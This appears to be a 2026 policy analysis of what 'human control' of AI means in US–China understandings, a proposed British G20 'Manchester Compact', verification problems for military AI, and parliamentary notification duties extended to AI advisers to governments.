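When Xi visited Washington in September, he publicly urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. China's written list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but does not mention human control. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

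Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

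China's account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should co-ordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

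The presidents may well have agreed on something, since leaders often settle a point in conversation and their officials write it down later. But until the two governments explain what the agreement requires, nobody can hold them to it. Bessent's two versions also differ. The first covers "any" military decision, while the second covers only the launch of a "major" operation, which would exclude the choice of targets once the operation had begun. Taken literally, his phrase about decisions "that SI makes" reverses the usual roles, with the AI deciding and a person involved in some unstated way.

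The 2024 statement covered far less than the newer understanding, but it was firmer because both governments published nearly the same words. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could spell out that understanding.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four elements:

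- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

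Britain is seeking the compact, but no text has been agreed so far. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so even a successful compact would be a political promise.

The American position is the largest obstacle. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had already rejected global AI rules when Burnham called for them at the UN in September. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that the risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The United States might therefore accept a voluntary text about managing risk, but probably not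 compulsory inspections. Xi's language is closer to Burnham's, but China could endorse human control without wanting outside experts in its companies.

A more basic difficulty with the first element is that governments would be promising something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. In a letter published at Burnham's request, the AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

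Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. His four elements mostly concern developers and would do little about AI advice to governments. A cabinet could use a safe, well-tested model, know it could switch the model off, and still adopt whatever the model ranked first. The cabinet would then comply with the compact even though the AI was in effect deciding its policies. A fifth element, on what governments disclose about their own use of AI, would fit Burnham's statement that elected governments must shape AI's future. It would also apply to his own new Cabinet committee on AI.

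### Three meanings of human control

The texts require different things of the human.

| Text | What the human has to do | Could another state check? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Take the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| CCW principles, 2019 | Remain responsible, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | Partly, by watching whether anyone is investigated after an unlawful attack |
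| CCW drafts, 2025 | Use judgement and control suited to the context | Partly, if the text set limits on area or time |
| Bessent's account, 2026 | Be "involved" | No, since neither side has explained what it requires |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Notice when AI goes wrong and be able to step in | Partly, if independent experts could test the models |

A decision can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A minister who signs every recommendation unread still takes the final step. An official with two seconds to press a stop button is formally able to intervene. A minister may also answer to parliament for a decision they never understood. The non-delegable core that Engin and colleagues describe requires more than any one of these, because they want the same person to make the decision and answer for it.

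Compliance is difficult to verify because the difference between a controlled and an uncontrolled system may be a software setting. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether an officer at a console is exercising judgement or just following the computer's recommendation. A drone that waits for its operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could ask to examine the code, but this would reveal military secrets, and the state could install different code after they left. A state that keeps its own logs could also falsify them.

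Governments may keep their promises to leave nuclear weapons under human control even without outside monitoring, because no leader wants to lose control of the country's arsenal. They have less reason to keep human operators in charge of battlefield drones, since drones without operators can react faster and don't depend on a control link that an enemy could jam.

### Telling legislatures

A government's own parliament might be able to see inside its systems even if other states can't. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that a government tell a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would cover offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive tools. A country could adopt it alone, without a treaty.

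In the notice, the government would confirm that it had identified internally who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and had weighed the likely harm against the military purpose. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable damage to others, without handing over the classified evidence. The committee would then publish a censored summary.

A ministry could easily fill in such a form without having done the work, so the committee could question the technical staff who carried out the review in a closed session. Several people would struggle to give consistent false accounts of which factors they weighed and who approved the result. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight, but it is plausible. The Robodebt inquiries give it some indirect support, since the Ombudsman who cleared that scheme had accepted officials'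 false explanation of a document.

Malik and colleagues then examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that five have privileged access to secret material, but at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. Legislatures often obtained that access by agreeing to stay out of current operations. Australia's committee may not review any particular operation, past, present or proposed. Britain's may consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister are both satisfied that it has ended, which lets the prime minister block scrutiny of the government. The exception is the US Congress's two intelligence committees, and only for covert intelligence operations. Different committees receive quarterly briefings on American military cyber operations, although the law requires notice within 48 hours of sensitive missions such as killing or capturing a named person.

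They coded the laws themselves and then had a language model repeat the coding in three separate runs. The model's ratings matched theirs exactly in only 53 per cent of cells, but in all three runs, as in their own coding, one of the six bodies could receive the notice. They acknowledge that this is a modest check, and a specialist in German or French law might still disagree.

One solution is Canada's law, under which a minister can stop a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation only if the review would do harm. The minister must give reasons and must lift the bar when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify someone outside the executive at the start, so that this person already holds the record when the delay ends. They argue that the duty should begin when someone authorises the weapon. If it began only once a government had completed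 its internal findings, the government could avoid notifying anyone by never completing them.

### What carries over to AI advisers

The Canadian mechanism would suit AI advice well. A minister could withhold the AI's ranking of benefit reforms from a committee until the bill was public, but would have to give written reasons for the delay and then release the ranking. Secrecy is much harder to justify here than for a cyber attack, so the delay could be short. The committee should also be able to question the officials who wrote the prompts, since they would know which options were dropped before the ranking.

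The trigger for giving notice is harder to copy. Someone authorises a weapon on a particular day, but there is no comparable moment when a minister starts to depend on a chatbot. A committee could not keep up with notices of every use. A workable duty might require notice when a department adopts an AI adviser for policy work, when the model behind it changes substantially, and when a minister introduces a bill whose main options an AI proposed or ranked. It would not cover a minister who talks through ideas with a chatbot at home.

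Advice also leaves no visible act to inspect, unlike a missile strike, which leaves physical damage and prompts people to ask who ordered it. If an AI's briefing omits the best option, the resulting policy still looks normal and carries a minister's signature, and a minister who ignored the AI could have chosen the same policy. Verification would have to rely on records made at the time and on people who could contradict those records.

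Governments also have less incentive to keep AI advisers within agreed limits than to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A government that hands nuclear launch decisions to software risks its own survival, while one that quietly lets an AI choose its benefit reforms may save money and lose nothing unless someone finds out. Other governments would hardly be harmed and have little reason to investigate. A treaty on AI advisers therefore can't depend on states policing each other, as arms control does. It would have to let people inside each country who do lose something, such as opposition members, auditors and claimants, check compliance.

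AI advice is in one respect an easier subject for international agreement than autonomous weapons, because willing states could start without the others, even if one government objected to the word "negotiate". A country is no weaker for recording the AI advice its ministers receive and showing it to a committee, even if its neighbours don't. Giving up autonomous weapons, however, may put a country at a disadvantage against an enemy that keeps them, which is why the refusal of Russia and the United States matters so much in Geneva.
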